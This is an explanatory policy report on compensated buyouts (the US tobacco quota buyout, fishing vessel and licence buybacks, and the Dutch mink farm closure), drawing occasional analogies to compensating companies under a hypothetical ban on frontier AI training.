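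Congress based payments on 2002 quota quantities, but it paid whoever owned the farm on the day the president signed the law. Nobody could add pounds after 2002, but people could still profit by buying quota in the hope of a buyout, since someone who bought a farm in 2003 qualified like any other owner. Using 2002 quantities also made the offer more generous, because national quotas for the two main types of tobacco fell by about 15% between 2002 and 2004. As a result, $7 per pound of 2002 quota was worth about $8.20 for each pound that an owner could still sell when the law passed.

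Producers received the full $3 rate if they had grown tobacco in all three years from 2002 to 2004, $2 if they had grown it in two of those years and $1 if in only one. Tenants and sharecroppers counted as producers if they had shared the risk of the crop.

USDA also had to prevent the national quota cuts from reducing these payments. In an example from the detailed rules (USDA 2005), a flue-cured farm had a quota of 1,000 pounds in 2002, 905 in 2003 and 810 in 2004, and sold all of it each year. USDA scaled the later figures back up to the 2002 level, so the grower received $1,000 for each year, or $3,000 in total.

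Tying payment to recent production discouraged struggling growers from quitting before the buyout. Growers had expected a buyout for years, and most proposals included money for people still growing. Foreman and McBride (2011) explain in *Policy Reform in the Tobacco Industry* that many struggling growers therefore carried on until the law passed, though they might otherwise have quit.

### What owners could refuse

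USDA offered each quota owner and producer a contract, but owners lost their quota whether or not they signed, and anyone who didn't sign received nothing. Sign-up ran from March to June 2005. Late applicants could still join, but they lost any instalments they had missed. Because owners couldn't keep their quota, they had no reason to hold out for a better price, and the government couldn't end up with only the least valuable quota, as it can in a voluntary buyback. Congress also declared the payments "full and fair consideration" for the loss, presumably to discourage lawsuits for more.

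From 2005 anyone could grow any amount of tobacco anywhere in the country, including people who had never owned quota. The government paid quota owners for the loss of their protection from competitors and the guaranteed price that came with it, but they could still grow tobacco. A ban on training frontier AI would stop everyone from doing it.

For a farmer who owned and grew 10,000 pounds in 2002, and who kept growing through 2004, the sum is simple. The owner's payment was $70,000 and the producer's payment $30,000, so the farmer received $10,000 a year for ten years. The $100,000 total overstates what this was worth in 2005, because money that arrives later is worth less. If the first payment is a year away and the interest rate is 4%, the present value is

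10,000 × (1 − 1.04⁻¹⁰) ÷ 0.04 ≈ $81,100.

At 7.5%, the lump sum is about $68,600. Reaves (2005), in *Some Implications of the Tobacco Buyout*, used these two rates to show farmers how much a lump sum might vary between banks.

Farmers could get a lump sum by signing over their payments to a bank or other financial institution, which then collected the instalments from USDA. To protect sellers, USDA set a minimum price using a discount rate two percentage points above the prime rate that banks charge their best customers. With a prime rate of 6%, the discount rate would be 8%, and the farmer in the example could not sell for less than about $67,100. Banks could offer reasonable prices because a federal agency, the Commodity Credit Corporation, owed the money whether or not cigarette sales held up.

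Many farmers sold their future payments to financial institutions. Brown (2013), in *The End of the Tobacco Transition Payment Program*, reports that as of 2012 USDA had paid $5.85 billion directly to growers and former quota owners. If USDA had made eight of the ten payments by then, about a quarter of the money had gone to financial institutions.

### Who received the money and who paid

Capehart put the total at $9.6 billion, paid to about 437,000 quota owners and 57,000 producers. A count based on 1999 records gives about 416,000 owners. Owners received about $6.7 billion, an average of roughly $15,000 each over the decade, and producers received about $2.9 billion, an average of roughly $51,000 each. Nearly all the producers also owned some quota, so they received both payments.

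Average payments varied widely between states. The average Kentucky grower sold about 7,500 pounds in 2002 and owned a little under half the quota, so would have received about $46,000 from both payments. The average North Carolina grower sold about 45,000 pounds and owned a third of the quota, so would have received about $239,000. According to the state estimates in Womach (2005), *Tobacco Quota Buyout*, the two states together were due two-thirds of all the money.

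USDA ran the programme through the same county offices that had administered the quotas, so it already had a record of almost every owner. When two people claimed the same quota, it paid neither until they agreed or had used up their appeals.

Taxpayers paid only the buyout's administrative costs. The rest came from quarterly charges on companies that made or imported tobacco products, and Congress capped spending from these charges at $10.14 billion. About half a billion dollars of that was for losses on tobacco the government still held under the old price guarantee. USDA divided the charges first among six kinds of product and then among companies by market share. Cigarettes accounted for 96.3% of the charges in the first year, cigars for 2.8%, and snuff and other tobacco for the rest.

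USDA's *Cost Benefit Analysis* (2005) counted 158 manufacturers and 666 importers that reported tobacco sales. It estimated the levy at 4.8 cents a pack, or 1.3% of the average price, and expected companies to pass most of it on. Smokers don't cut back much when prices rise slightly, so they probably paid for most of the buyout. The levy was easy to collect because the companies stayed in business. A similar levy on AI companies might be harder to collect, since a ban could put them out of business.

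The buyout also saved the tobacco companies money. Under the Phase II agreement, a buyout funded by the companies cancelled their remaining payments to growers and owners, about $2.6 billion. The companies also sued to recover what they had already paid for 2004. Growers' representatives argued that this left growers with nothing that year, since the buyout money would not start until 2005. The courts sided with the companies at first, and by early 2005 the case had gone to the North Carolina Supreme Court.

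Congress expected companies to dispute their shares of the new charge too, because a smaller bill for one meant larger bills for the others. USDA had to tell each company its own and its competitors' market shares. A company could object within 30 business days, but it had to pay the undisputed part at once and could put only the rest in escrow. If USDA rejected the objection or didn't answer in time, the company could go to a federal court, which could order a refund with interest. The formula itself gave companies some grounds for complaint. For example, it counted cigars by number rather than weight, so a company paid as much for a small cheap cigar as for a large expensive one.

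The payments seem to have cost what Congress expected. Two months before the last instalment in January 2014, Brown still put the total at about $9.6 billion. The total was predictable because the rates and quantities had been fixed from the start and nobody had to guess how many owners would come forward.

### What happened to tobacco farming

Dohlman and colleagues compared farm surveys from 2004 and 2005 and estimated that about 27,000 growers, or 54%, stopped growing flue-cured or burley tobacco within a year. Among burley growers, 41% quit farming and another 15% switched to other products. Flue-cured growers were more likely to give up tobacco (63%) but less likely to quit farming (27%), probably because their farms were larger and more diversified.

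The buyout only partly caused these exits. The number of tobacco farms had already fallen from about 180,000 in 1982 to 57,000 in 2002. Some farmers who left in 2005 had stayed only to qualify for payment, so the buyout delayed their exit and then made the drop look sharper.

Output fell less than the number of farms, as the figures from Dohlman and colleagues show.

| | 2004 | 2005 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
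| Flue-cured output (million pounds) | 521 | 381 | 499 |
| Burley output (million pounds) | 292 | 204 | 202 |
| Flue-cured price per pound | $1.84 | $1.47 | $1.75 |
| Burley price per pound | $1.99 | $1.56 | $1.66 |

Tobacco prices fell just over 20% in the first year, at the lower end of what economists had predicted. Cheaper leaf, helped by a weaker dollar, revived exports, and flue-cured output had nearly recovered by 2008. Burley output stayed about 30% below its 2004 level. Four years after the buyout, combined output of the two types was still 14% below 2004, although one North Carolina economist had estimated beforehand that American output might rise by as much as half without the programme.

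Production moved to fewer, larger farms. The average flue-cured farm grew 32 acres of tobacco in 2004 and 84 in 2007, while the average burley farm went from 5 acres to about 10. Without a guaranteed price, growers turned to contracts with buyers. About 71% of burley farms sold under contract in 2006, up from 31% two years earlier.

A University of Illinois study, described in ScienceBlog's *Tobacco farmers a model for deregulation?*, found that the number of tobacco farms in Kentucky fell from just over 40,000 to about 8,500 in ten years, while productivity rose by 44%. Productivity dropped at first, which the study attributed to farmers who stopped investing once they knew a buyout was coming.

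The buyout eliminated all tobacco quotas, but most tobacco production continued. Congress hadn't set out to reduce tobacco growing, so this didn't mean the buyout had failed. Some health advocates had wanted to keep the quotas because they limited production.

### Whether $7 was too much

The case that Congress overpaid starts with the market. Kentucky quota sold for $2.58 a pound in 2001, and even after discounting ten instalments at 5%, the $7 was worth about $5.40, more than twice as much. Dohlman and colleagues calculate that $7 equalled 16 years of average rent for flue-cured quota and 21 years for burley. These figures depend on which rents one uses, and at the higher rents of 2003 the payment covers only 11 or 12 years. Either way, it is far more than the five years that buyers seemed to be counting on. (Congress had been at least as generous to peanut farmers in 2002, when it ended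 a similar system and paid owners the equivalent of 24 years' rent.)

Owners could reply that the sale price was a poor guide to value. Only active growers could buy, usually within one county, and the price was low partly because people feared that the government would abolish the asset. A government that compensates owners at a price depressed by its own expected decision is arguably paying too little. Australia avoided this problem by using prices from before the massacre. If the rent had been safe, even 40 cents a year forever would have been worth $8 at 5% interest, and most of the earlier bills had proposed paying $8. At 2003 rents, the right would have been worth about $12. USDA took a middle position and thought $7 was within the range that several universities had estimated.

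The disagreement is about how long the quotas would have lasted and how large they would have been. At a steady rent of 60 cents and 5% interest, the payment was worth about 12 years of rent, so owners gained unless the system would have survived longer than that. But quotas shrank by about 8% a year from 2002 to 2004. If that had continued, the rent on each pound still held in 2004 would have been worth about $4.40, even if the system had never ended. The buyout paid about $6.30 for the same pound in present value. Rents might have risen as quota became scarcer, which would narrow the gap. The lost Phase II money, equal to more than a quarter of all the buyout payments, would also narrow it. Owners probably did somewhat better than they would have under the old system, though by much less than the Kentucky sale prices suggest.

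The $3 for growers is harder to justify as compensation. Between 2004 and 2005 the price of flue-cured tobacco fell by 37 cents a pound, but growers who rented quota no longer had to pay a rent that Dohlman and colleagues estimate at 66 cents. For burley, the price fell by 43 cents and the rent saved was 52 cents. Growers who rented all their quota were therefore better off on each pound before they received any payment. Growers who owned their quota had no rent to save, so they took the full price cut, but they also received the $7.

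## Auctions for volunteers in fishing buybacks

Owners of fishing boats can generally refuse a buyback and keep fishing, so the government usually holds an auction to find out what each owner would accept. Congress could choose a price for tobacco quota without an auction because owners lost the quota whether or not they took the money.

Governments buy boats and licences because too many of them are chasing the same fish. Nobody owns a wild fish until someone catches it, so a skipper who leaves fish in the water to breed mostly leaves them for competitors. *Commercial Fishing* (Read and Buck 1997), a Congressional Research Service paper, describes how catches per boat then fall and owners respond by buying bigger engines and better equipment. Limits on the total catch can make matters worse, because the fastest boats get most of the fish before the season closes. The fleet ends up able to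 catch far more than the stock can replace. By 1995 the US government classed 56 of the country's 201 fish stocks, or 28%, as overused.

Buying out part of the fleet leaves more fish for each boat that stays. It also gives money to people who have had a few bad years, and governments have run several buybacks as disaster relief. These aims conflict over price, because a government trying to remove as much fishing as possible wants to pay each seller as little as it can, whereas relief means paying more.

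### The Pacific groundfish auction

Much of the West Coast fleet catches groundfish, which live on or near the seabed, by towing nets called trawls. After Congress excluded foreign fleets in 1976, the American trawl fleet there tripled in three years. By the mid-1980s landings of some important species had fallen by more than 60%. Managers capped the number of trawl permits in 1994, but overfishing continued, and in 2000 the federal government declared the fishery a disaster. In February 2003 Congress authorised a buyback of up to $46 million, funded by a $10 million grant and a $36 million loan that the remaining fleet would repay over 30 years.

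The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Magnuson-Stevens Act Provisions; Fishing Capacity Reduction Program; Pacific Coast Groundfish Fishery* (2003), its invitation to bid, set out the rules. Each trawl permit owner who wanted to leave named a single price for the groundfish permit, any other federal fishing permits for the boat, its state permits for Dungeness crab and pink shrimp, and the boat's right to fish at all. A permit owner without a boat could bid jointly with a boat owner.

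The agency then divided each bid by the boat's past revenue from selling its catch:

score = bid ÷ average annual revenue.

The buyback accepted bids from the lowest score up until the next bid would have exceeded the budget. Average revenue meant the mean of the boat's three best years from 1998 to 2001 (Strabo, Reimer and Sanchirico, 2026, *Who benefits from capacity reduction programs?*). A hypothetical example with two boats shows how the more expensive one can win.

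| | Boat A | Boat B |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 1998 | $180,000 | $500,000 |
| Revenue in 1999 | $200,000 | $620,000 |
| Revenue in 2000 | $220,000 | $680,000 |
| Revenue in 2001 | $150,000 | $350,000 |
| Average of best three years | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Bid | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Score | 150% | 100% |
| Annual revenue removed per dollar | $0.67 | $1.00 |

Boat B costs twice as much but lands three times as much fish by value, so the agency buys B first. With $600,000 to spend, an auction that looked only at price would have bought A and another boat like it, and removed $400,000 of fishing a year. Buying B removes $600,000. (An auction for AI chips could divide by computing capacity in the same way.)

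The scoring years ended before Congress passed the law, so owners could not raise their scores by fishing harder once they expected an auction. Counting only the best three years protected owners who lost a season to a breakdown. Some owners asked to submit their own evidence of higher sales, but the agency insisted on official landing records.

Bidding ran from 4 to 29 August 2003, and 108 owners asked for a total of $59.8 million. In November, in a notice with the same title as the invitation, the National Marine Fisheries Service announced that it had accepted 92 bids. It later dropped one. The agency's *Fishery conservation and management* lists a final count of 91 boats and 239 permits for $45.7 million, or about $502,000 a boat. The 16 bids the agency rejected in the auction averaged about $877,000 and lost because they were high relative to the owners' catch.

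The accepted bidders' contracts would become void unless a majority of those who would repay the loan voted to approve the fees. Crab and shrimp fishers voted too, because the sellers were giving up permits in those fisheries and the remaining boats there would share the cost. With votes weighted by fishery, about 86% were in favour, and the 91 boats stopped fishing for good on 4 December.

The owners could keep the boats and use them for something else, but the boats could never fish again in any waters or be sold abroad. Boats with only a state registration had to be scrapped. When some people asked the agency to scrap every boat, it replied that letting owners keep the hulls removed more fishing for less money. The sellers could still fish by joining another crew or buying another boat with a permit, and the agency said it had no legal power to stop them.

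The retired boats made up about a third of the active trawl fleet but had earned 40% of its revenue in 2002. The auction therefore bought boats that earned somewhat more than average, which is unusual for a voluntary scheme.

### Repayment by the boats that stayed

The remaining boats repaid the loan through a fee on the value of their landings, which fish buyers deducted and sent to the agency. Groundfish trawlers owed $28.4 million at 6.97% interest and initially paid a 5% fee. Crab boats paid between 0.16% and 1.24%, depending on the state, and shrimp boats paid between 1.5% and 5%.

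The groundfish loan has shrunk slowly. The agency collected no fees in 2004 or 2005, while interest built up. Interest alone came to about $2 million a year, and a 5% fee raises that much only if the fleet lands nearly $40 million of fish a year. According to Strabo and colleagues, the fees collected by 2010 hadn't been enough to cover interest and principal.

By contrast, the crab and shrimp fleets had repaid all six of their loans by 2017. The groundfish fee was 3.5% from January 2020, according to NOAA's *Pacific Coast Groundfish Buyback* (2020), and 2.25% from January 2025, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Pacific Coast Groundfish Buyback Program*. *Pacific Coast Groundfish Buyback Program* also reports that the government cut the groundfish loan's principal by $5.9 million in August 2020 under an act of Congress. Taxpayers therefore seem to have paid more than the original $10 million.

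Two evaluations examine whether the buyback was worth what the remaining owners paid. In *Can vessel buybacks pay off*, Holland, Steiner and Warlick (2017) valued the buyback using the catch shares that managers introduced in 2011, which give each permit owner a fixed percentage of the total catch. The shares depended on catches up to 2003, and the remaining owners received those that would otherwise have gone to the retired permits. Holland and colleagues estimated the yearly profit from these extra shares and compared it with the yearly cost of the loan. They concluded that the profit could justify the cost, at least when a buyback comes with catch shares. Their method can't show what the buyback would have achieved alone, because catch shares may also make each fish more profitable to catch.

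Strabo and colleagues calculated how much of each port's groundfish revenue in 1998–2001 had gone to boats that later sold in the buyback. The share was 61% in Eureka, in northern California, and 15% in San Francisco. They then compared how revenues changed after 2003, in the seven years before catch shares began, for boats in ports that had lost a large share and boats in ports that had lost little. Their main sample was 70 trawlers that had fished for groundfish every year from 1994 to 2010.

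For each extra percentage point of local fishing that the buyback removed, the remaining trawlers earned 1.4% more. The average trawler's port had lost 27.7% of its fishing, which works out at about 47% more revenue a year. The boats didn't make noticeably more trips but caught more fish on each one, though some of the extra catch was cheaper species. Strabo and colleagues found no clear gain for boats that use fixed gear instead of trawls, or when they added trawlers that fished less regularly.

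| Share of port's groundfish revenue that the buyback removed | Revenue gain compared with the first group | Average gain per trawler after costs and fees, 2004–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | – | –$10,000 |
| 10–20% | 45% | $432,000 |
| 20–40% | 27% | $299,000 |
| Over 40% | 137% | $596,000 |

Across all 70 trawlers, revenue rose by an estimated $67.7 million over the seven years. Strabo and colleagues assumed that fuel, wages and other variable costs took 55% of it, which leaves about $30 million, or $4.66 for each dollar of fees. After subtracting the $6.5 million in fees, the gain was roughly $24 million.

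That ratio is too favorable because the fees started late and were too small to pay off the loan. Strabo and colleagues also compared the gains, about $4.4 million a year, with the roughly $2.9 million a year needed to repay the loan in equal payments over 30 years. This gives a ratio of 1.52, which would have been 1.19 if the industry had borrowed the whole $46 million. These lower ratios are probably fairer. If anything, they are too strict, because they assign the entire loan to 70 boats when many others were also paying.

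The comparison between ports assumes that revenues in all of them would have followed the same trend without the buyback. The data fail a test of that assumption, because revenues had already been falling in the ports that went on to lose the most boats. Strabo and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate too low, since the decline would probably have continued. But if those ports were at a temporary low point, revenues would have partly recovered anyway and the estimate is too high. Results for the Dungeness crab fleet give some reassurance, because the buyback removed crab permits in a different pattern along the coast and crab boats also gained more where more of the local fleet had left.

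Every trawler paid the same percentage fee, including those in ports where hardly anyone had sold. Holland and colleagues had already warned that the people repaying a loan like this may not be the ones who benefit. Strabo and colleagues suggest basing fees on how much local fishing the buyback removed, or limiting how many boats it takes from any one port.

### Cheap licences and adverse selection

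A voluntary offer tends to attract the assets that are worth least to their owners, a problem economists call adverse selection. Read and Buck write that the first fishers to sell usually have the oldest and least efficient boats, so a buyback can remove many boats but only a modest amount of fishing. The groundfish auction reduced this problem by scoring bids against past revenue.

Washington State tried three ways of buying salmon licences between 1995 and 1998. It bought only the licences and let owners keep their boats. *Washington State Commercial Salmon Fishery Buyback Programs, 1995-1998* (Muse 1999) compares the three for the Alaskan agency that limits fishing permits.

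In 1995 the state accepted the lowest offers, regardless of the owner's catch. One troller (a fisher who uses lines) asked for only $552.71. Buying on price alone made some sense, because all licences of one type carried the same rights and an idle owner could sell to a busy one. In 1996–97 the state divided each offer by a measure of the income its owner had lost as salmon declined. This favoured the most successful fishers, who had lost the most, as the state intended. In 1998 it published fixed prices and held a lottery when too many people applied.

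| | 1995: lowest price | 1996–97: lowest price relative to lost income | 1998: fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troll licences | 190 at an average of $9,136 | 72 at an average of $31,740 | 100 at $7,500 |
| Columbia River gillnet licences | 83 at an average of $21,998 | 52 at an average of $45,145 | 61 at $10,000 |

The 1995 auction should have found the lowest price owners would accept, but three years later 146 trollers offered to sell for less than the 1995 average. Muse gives several reasons why people bid too high. The state paid each winner the amount they had bid, so an owner who bid the lowest price they would accept would gain hardly anything by selling. The state also announced its budget and didn't suggest that it might hold money back if bids were too high. It set a maximum of $100,000 a licence, and eight trollers and six Columbia River gillnetters bid exactly that.

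Muse suggests paying each winner the next higher bid. If two owners bid $10,000 and $12,000 and only the lower bid wins, the state would pay $12,000. Owners would then have less reason to ask for more than their true price, though Muse isn't sure how well this would work. Oregon used another approach in the early 1980s, running several rounds and choosing its cut-off after seeing the offers.

The size of the budget may also affect bids. In a second phase in 1998, Washington used almost the same scoring rule as in 1996–97 for Columbia River gillnetters, but with about $250,000 instead of $2.3 million. The average accepted bid fell from about $45,000 to about $27,000. Muse thinks owners may have bid lower because there was less money, although the $10,000 fixed price from a few weeks earlier may also have lowered their expectations.

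The Pacific groundfish auction had some of the same faults. The agency announced its budget, held one round, and paid winners what they asked. It accepted 85% of the bids, so competition between sellers was weak, and many of the winners could probably have asked for more and still won.

### Licences that would have lapsed anyway

Washington State bought back salmon licences for far more than their market price. Brokers and fishers told Muse that a Puget Sound gillnet licence was worth roughly $500 to $2,000 before the buyback, when residents paid $480 a year to renew one. In 1998 the state offered $12,000, and 568 owners applied for 172 places. The state paid $30,000 for a Puget Sound seine licence, which allows fishing with a large encircling net and had a market price of perhaps $2,000 to $5,000.

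Many owners were already giving up their licences without payment, and the state sold or renewed fewer each year. Muse estimates that expired licences accounted for 56% of the fall in Puget Sound gillnet licences between 1993 and 1999, and 58% of the fall in seine licences. In the troll and Columbia River gillnet fleets, where the state had been buying licences since 1995, expiry accounted for only 20% and 11% of the fall.

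Muse doesn't estimate how many of the purchased licences would have lapsed anyway, but his figures allow a rough guess. Puget Sound gillnet licences fell from 1,075 in 1993 to 854 in 1997, before the state bought any there. At that rate, about 44% of the remaining licences would have lapsed within ten years. The share may have been higher among the 172 licences the state bought, because owners who were keen to sell had probably been closer than others to giving up.

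Fishery managers told Muse that the purchases had also probably removed little fishing at the time. The state had bought more than half of the 1994 number of troll licences by the end of 1998, but most licence holders were landing no salmon. Only 96 of 422 landed any in 1995, and only 51 of 315 did in 1997.

The spending may still have been worthwhile, because the state also wanted to help people whose income had collapsed, and unused licences could come back into use if salmon recovered. Running costs were also low, at about 3% of spending in 1995 and just over 2% in 1996–97, compared with 16% for Australia's gun buyback, where collecting and destroying guns cost much more than cancelling licences.

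### Idle permits and returning sellers

Latent capacity is licences or equipment that are idle when a buyback runs but that their owners can bring into use afterwards. The US General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal programmes for Congress, looked for it in three fisheries. GAO's *Commercial Fisheries* (2000) covers about $130 million of the $140 million that the federal government had provided for fishing buybacks since 1995.

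| Fishery | Cost | What the government bought | Share of the catch it removed | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England groundfish, 1995–98 | $24.4 million | 79 boats and their permits | 19% | About 15% of the removed catch had returned by 1998 |
| Bering Sea pollock, 1998 | $90.2 million | 9 of 30 factory trawlers | 10% | No capacity returned, and owners idled four more boats |
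| Washington salmon, 1995–98 | about $14 million | 827 state permits | 24% of one fleet in 1995–96, 14% of two fleets in 1998 | No return by 1998, while the salmon catch fell by 40% |

The buybacks initially removed between 10% and 24% of fishing capacity, and GAO found that the gain had begun to erode in only one of the three fisheries. Managers in New England weren't issuing new permits, but they had already issued 1,763, and the buyback removed 79 of them, less than 5%. Owners there can keep a permit without catching anything. By the 1998 season, 62 previously inactive boats were landing groundfish. AI chips in storage could replace the ones a government buys in the same way.

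The 62 boats had over two-thirds of the potential capacity of the boats the government had bought, judging by length, tonnage and engine power. They caught about 1.5 million pounds, which GAO counted as a return of 10% of the 15 million that the retired boats had landed in 1996. Another 5% came from sellers who had bought other boats with the buyback money and fished them harder than the previous owners had. In total, 15% of the removed catch had come back, but the 62 boats had the capacity to catch much more.

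GAO also interviewed 54 of the 73 New England sellers by telephone. Twenty-six were still active in the groundfish fishery, some as crew, and nine now fished mainly for lobster, which was already overfished in much of its range. Most said they had sold because fishing rules kept getting tighter, and only two because they had decided to retire.

Many Washington sellers moved elsewhere, and GAO found 229 of them fishing in Oregon or Alaska in 1998. Nobody had returned to salmon fishing in Washington because there was too little to catch, but GAO warned that the many unused permits could be used again if the fish recovered.

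The Bering Sea buyback held up best, and it differed from the others in more than price. Congress barred new factory trawlers except as replacements, and the government scrapped eight of the nine boats it bought and banned the ninth from US fishing. The law also encouraged the owners of the other 21 to form a cooperative that divided a guaranteed share of the catch among its members. An owner with a guaranteed share gains nothing by racing other boats for fish, so the cooperative left four more boats in port and still caught its full allocation in 1999. But agreement is much easier among the owners of 30 boats than among New England's hundreds of permit owners.

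Buying boats doesn't stop the remaining owners from improving theirs. Read and Buck call such improvements "capital stuffing". Muse points out that salmon fishers in a fleet with a fixed number of licences could still lengthen their boats, fit stronger engines, hire more crew or follow spotter planes. GAO recommended that future buybacks keep sellers out of overcrowded fisheries, restrict unused permits and reduce the incentive to race for fish.

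The Pacific groundfish buyback dealt with only part of this. Sellers also gave up their crab and shrimp permits, but a commenter on the plan estimated that Oregon had at least 100 idle crab permits. Oregon also had a rule that it would issue new shrimp permits by lottery if the number of active ones fell below 150. It had 186 at the time, so a large enough federal buyback would have triggered the lottery. The agency said the states would have to deal with idle permits themselves.

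### Building boats for the next buyback

Buybacks may also make fleets larger, because owners who expect a future government to pay for surplus boats have a reason to build or expand now. Strabo and colleagues cite this argument from Clark, Munro and Sumaila, who made it in 2005 and developed it with Sutinen in 2007.

Suppose a boat costs $1 million to build and would earn $900,000 from fishing over its life, in today's money, so it isn't worth building. If the owner sees an even chance of a buyback that would pay $300,000 more than the boat would then be worth in the fishery, that chance adds $150,000 to the boat's expected value. The total rises to $1.05 million, and the boat becomes worth building. The government may later pay to remove a boat that was built only because its owner hoped for a buyback.

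A government could avoid this by ruling out further buybacks, but owners might not believe it, because once a fleet is too large, another buyback looks sensible. Economists call this a time-consistency problem. American fishers had good reason to expect more buybacks. By 1999, GAO had counted ten federally funded buybacks since 1976. Washington State had run four salmon buybacks in the 1970s and early 1980s, before the three in the 1990s.

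There is little direct evidence that anyone built a boat in anticipation of a buyback. Muse thinks some salmon fishers may have kept renewing licences they would otherwise have dropped, to qualify for payment. Some struggling tobacco growers similarly stayed in business until the buyout passed. Putting off leaving raises the cost of a buyback, but it isn't the overbuilding that Clark and colleagues predict.

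Closing the fishery to new boats is the most obvious remedy, and it seems to have worked in the Bering Sea. It isn't enough if idle permits remain, as in New England, or if existing owners can upgrade their boats. The Pacific trawl fleet had been closed to newcomers for nine years before its buyback and was still too large.

Using past years to score bids also helps, but only against expansion aimed at a buyback already under discussion. An owner anticipating a later buyback doesn't know which years will count, and the current year might be one of them.

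Catch shares go further, because a bigger boat doesn't entitle its owner to more fish. But if owners expect managers to base shares on recent catches, they have a reason to fish harder until the shares are issued. Strabo and colleagues note that Clark and colleagues raised this problem in 2007. Pacific managers addressed it by announcing, at the time of the buyback, that catches after 2003 wouldn't count towards shares. The gains that Strabo and colleagues measured lasted until catch shares began in 2011, and they think the early cut-off is the likely reason that upgrading didn't erode them. This is plausible, but they had no similar fishery without a cut-off for comparison.

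Making the remaining fleet repay the cost could weaken the incentive a little more. Owners who expect to pay for the next buyback would gain less from it as a group, and in the Pacific they could have voted it down. But a single owner who plans to sell would still profit, because the remaining owners would pay.

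## A closing date and a loss formula for Dutch mink farms

Unlike fishing boat owners, Dutch mink farmers could not choose to stay in business. A 2013 law banned fur farming but let existing farms continue until 1 January 2024, with grants for demolishing or converting their sheds. After the coronavirus spread through the farms in 2020, parliament brought the closing date forward to 8 January 2021 and compensated farmers for the three years they lost.

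### Eleven years' notice

The Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, first voted for an end to mink farming in 1999. Members argued that mink are solitary predators that suffer on commercial farms, and that producing fur didn't justify this suffering. The government proposed a ban in 2001 but withdrew it after a change of cabinet. Krista van Velzen, a Socialist member, introduced another bill in 2006, and it became law in January 2013. The Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2020), the government's explanation of the later change to the closing date, sets out this history.

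Farmers could use the transition period only if they registered with the government within four weeks of the law taking effect. They also needed to have had mink, or a permit and housing for mink, on the day it took effect. Until 2024 they could not expand, and they could transfer the farm only in special circumstances. So nobody could start or enlarge a mink farm in the hope of a payout.

Farmers who stopped could apply for grants to demolish their sheds or convert them to another use. Parliament wanted to keep derelict buildings out of the countryside and help farmers start new businesses. European Union rules allow a government to pay for closing a farm only if the owner would otherwise have kept it open. The European Commission therefore approved the demolition grants only until the end of 2022. It considered that an owner who closed in the last year before the ban would give up too little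 in return for the grant.

In 2014 the fur farmers' federation and several farmers sued the state, arguing among other things that the law violated the right to property under the European Convention on Human Rights. The district court in The Hague agreed and suspended the law, but an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015. It found that the state had struck a fair balance, mainly because farmers could have seen the ban coming and had eleven years to prepare. The Supreme Court upheld this ruling in 2016. The farmers then complained about the Dutch ruling that future income isn't protected property to the European Court of Human Rights, which declared the complaint inadmissible in 2017.

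So the state could end the industry without buying it out, as long as it gave enough notice. The value of that notice can be estimated roughly from the agriculture ministry's later valuation of a year's production, which was €51 per breeding female after subtracting the costs a farmer saves by stopping. At that rate, a farm with 10,000 females would earn about €5.6 million towards its buildings and equipment over eleven years, or about €4.2 million in present value at 5% interest. Pelt buyers pay this money, so it costs the state nothing.

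Advance notice of a ban is worth much less to owners whose business is losing money. In the debate recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een wetgevingsoverleg* (2020), Geurts, a Christian Democrat, recalled the judges' view that a transition period in which farms made no profit at all could not count as compensation, because farmers would be no better off than under an immediate ban.

A notice period also lets the harmful practice continue until the ban takes effect. Parliament accepted eleven more years of mink farming, which it considered wrong, but the government was unwilling to wait three years once mink had become a health risk. A government that banned frontier AI for fear of a catastrophe would have the same problem, because notice long enough to replace payment would leave the danger in place for years.

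### The virus and the new date

Mink on Dutch farms began testing positive for the coronavirus in April 2020. The authorities killed the animals on every infected farm, but new infections kept appearing and nobody could establish how the virus was reaching the farms. In August the government's expert team on animal diseases that infect people advised closing the whole industry after the pelting season in November and December. The team feared that mink would keep the virus circulating and pass it back to people. On 28 August the cabinet announced it would follow the advice.

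By late November the authorities had emptied 70 sites, killing about 423,000 adult females and 2.4 million pups, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2020), the government's written answers to questions about the bill. More than half of the country's mink had been on infected farms.

Before the summer, parliament had adopted a motion by Geurts and Bromet, a GreenLeft member, for an attractive offer to farmers who stopped early, deliberately without a ban. The agriculture minister, Carola Schouten, went further and made closure compulsory.

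Ouwehand, of the Party for the Animals, argued that Schouten had chosen the more expensive option. She said the government could have halted breeding under public health law, as it had closed cafés and gyms, and paid farmers the same modest support as other businesses. The government replied that public health law gave it no power over livestock farms. Animal health law did allow a ban on breeding, but only while the disease was a threat.

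Schouten thought the state had to pay a reasonable amount because it was breaking its own promise about 2024. Without compensation, farmers could fight the ban in court for years and might win payment anyway, but paying too much would risk breaking European state aid rules. Her first draft of the law allowed the minister to compensate farmers but did not require it. The Raad van State (2020), the council that advises the Dutch government on bills, said that farmers who met the conditions should have a right to payment, and the government changed the text.

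The law gave farmers 14 days after publication to get rid of any remaining mink. Most had already killed their breeding animals along with that year's pups during the pelting season. When the committee debated the bill on 30 November, only four farms still had mink.

### The payment formula

The final rules are in the Staatscourant's *Besluit van de Minister van Landbouw, Natuur en Voedselkwaliteit* (2021), a decision that Schouten published in the official gazette in February 2021. They covered only the losses from closing three years early, since the Supreme Court had ruled that the 2024 ban itself gave farmers no right to compensation. A farm could claim for four kinds of loss:

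- Lost income, at €51 a year for three years for each breeding female the farm was permitted to keep.
- The owners' own work, at €133,000 for each full-time owner.
- Staff severance, at 60% of what the farm legally owed the workers it dismissed.
- Lost exports, at €5 for each breeding female the farm had reported in 2020.

The ministry then subtracted 15% as the normal societal risk deduction, the share of a loss that Dutch law leaves with the business as an ordinary risk. If F is the number of permitted females, W the number of full-time owners, S the severance owed and R the number of females reported in 2020, then

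payment = 0.85 × (153F + 133,000W + 0.6S + 5R).

The €51 came from published norms for a standard farm with 1,500 females. Each female has an average of 5.5 pups a year, so the farm produces 8,250 pelts. At €24 each, they sell for €198,000. A farm that closes saves €121,980 on labour and costs such as feed, water and manure disposal. That leaves €76,020 a year to cover costs the farmer can't avoid, such as buildings and equipment, or about €51 per female.

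The ministry could apply one standard to everyone because mink farms are very similar, as AI chips of the same model are. The standard also let farmers estimate their compensation while they decided what to do next.

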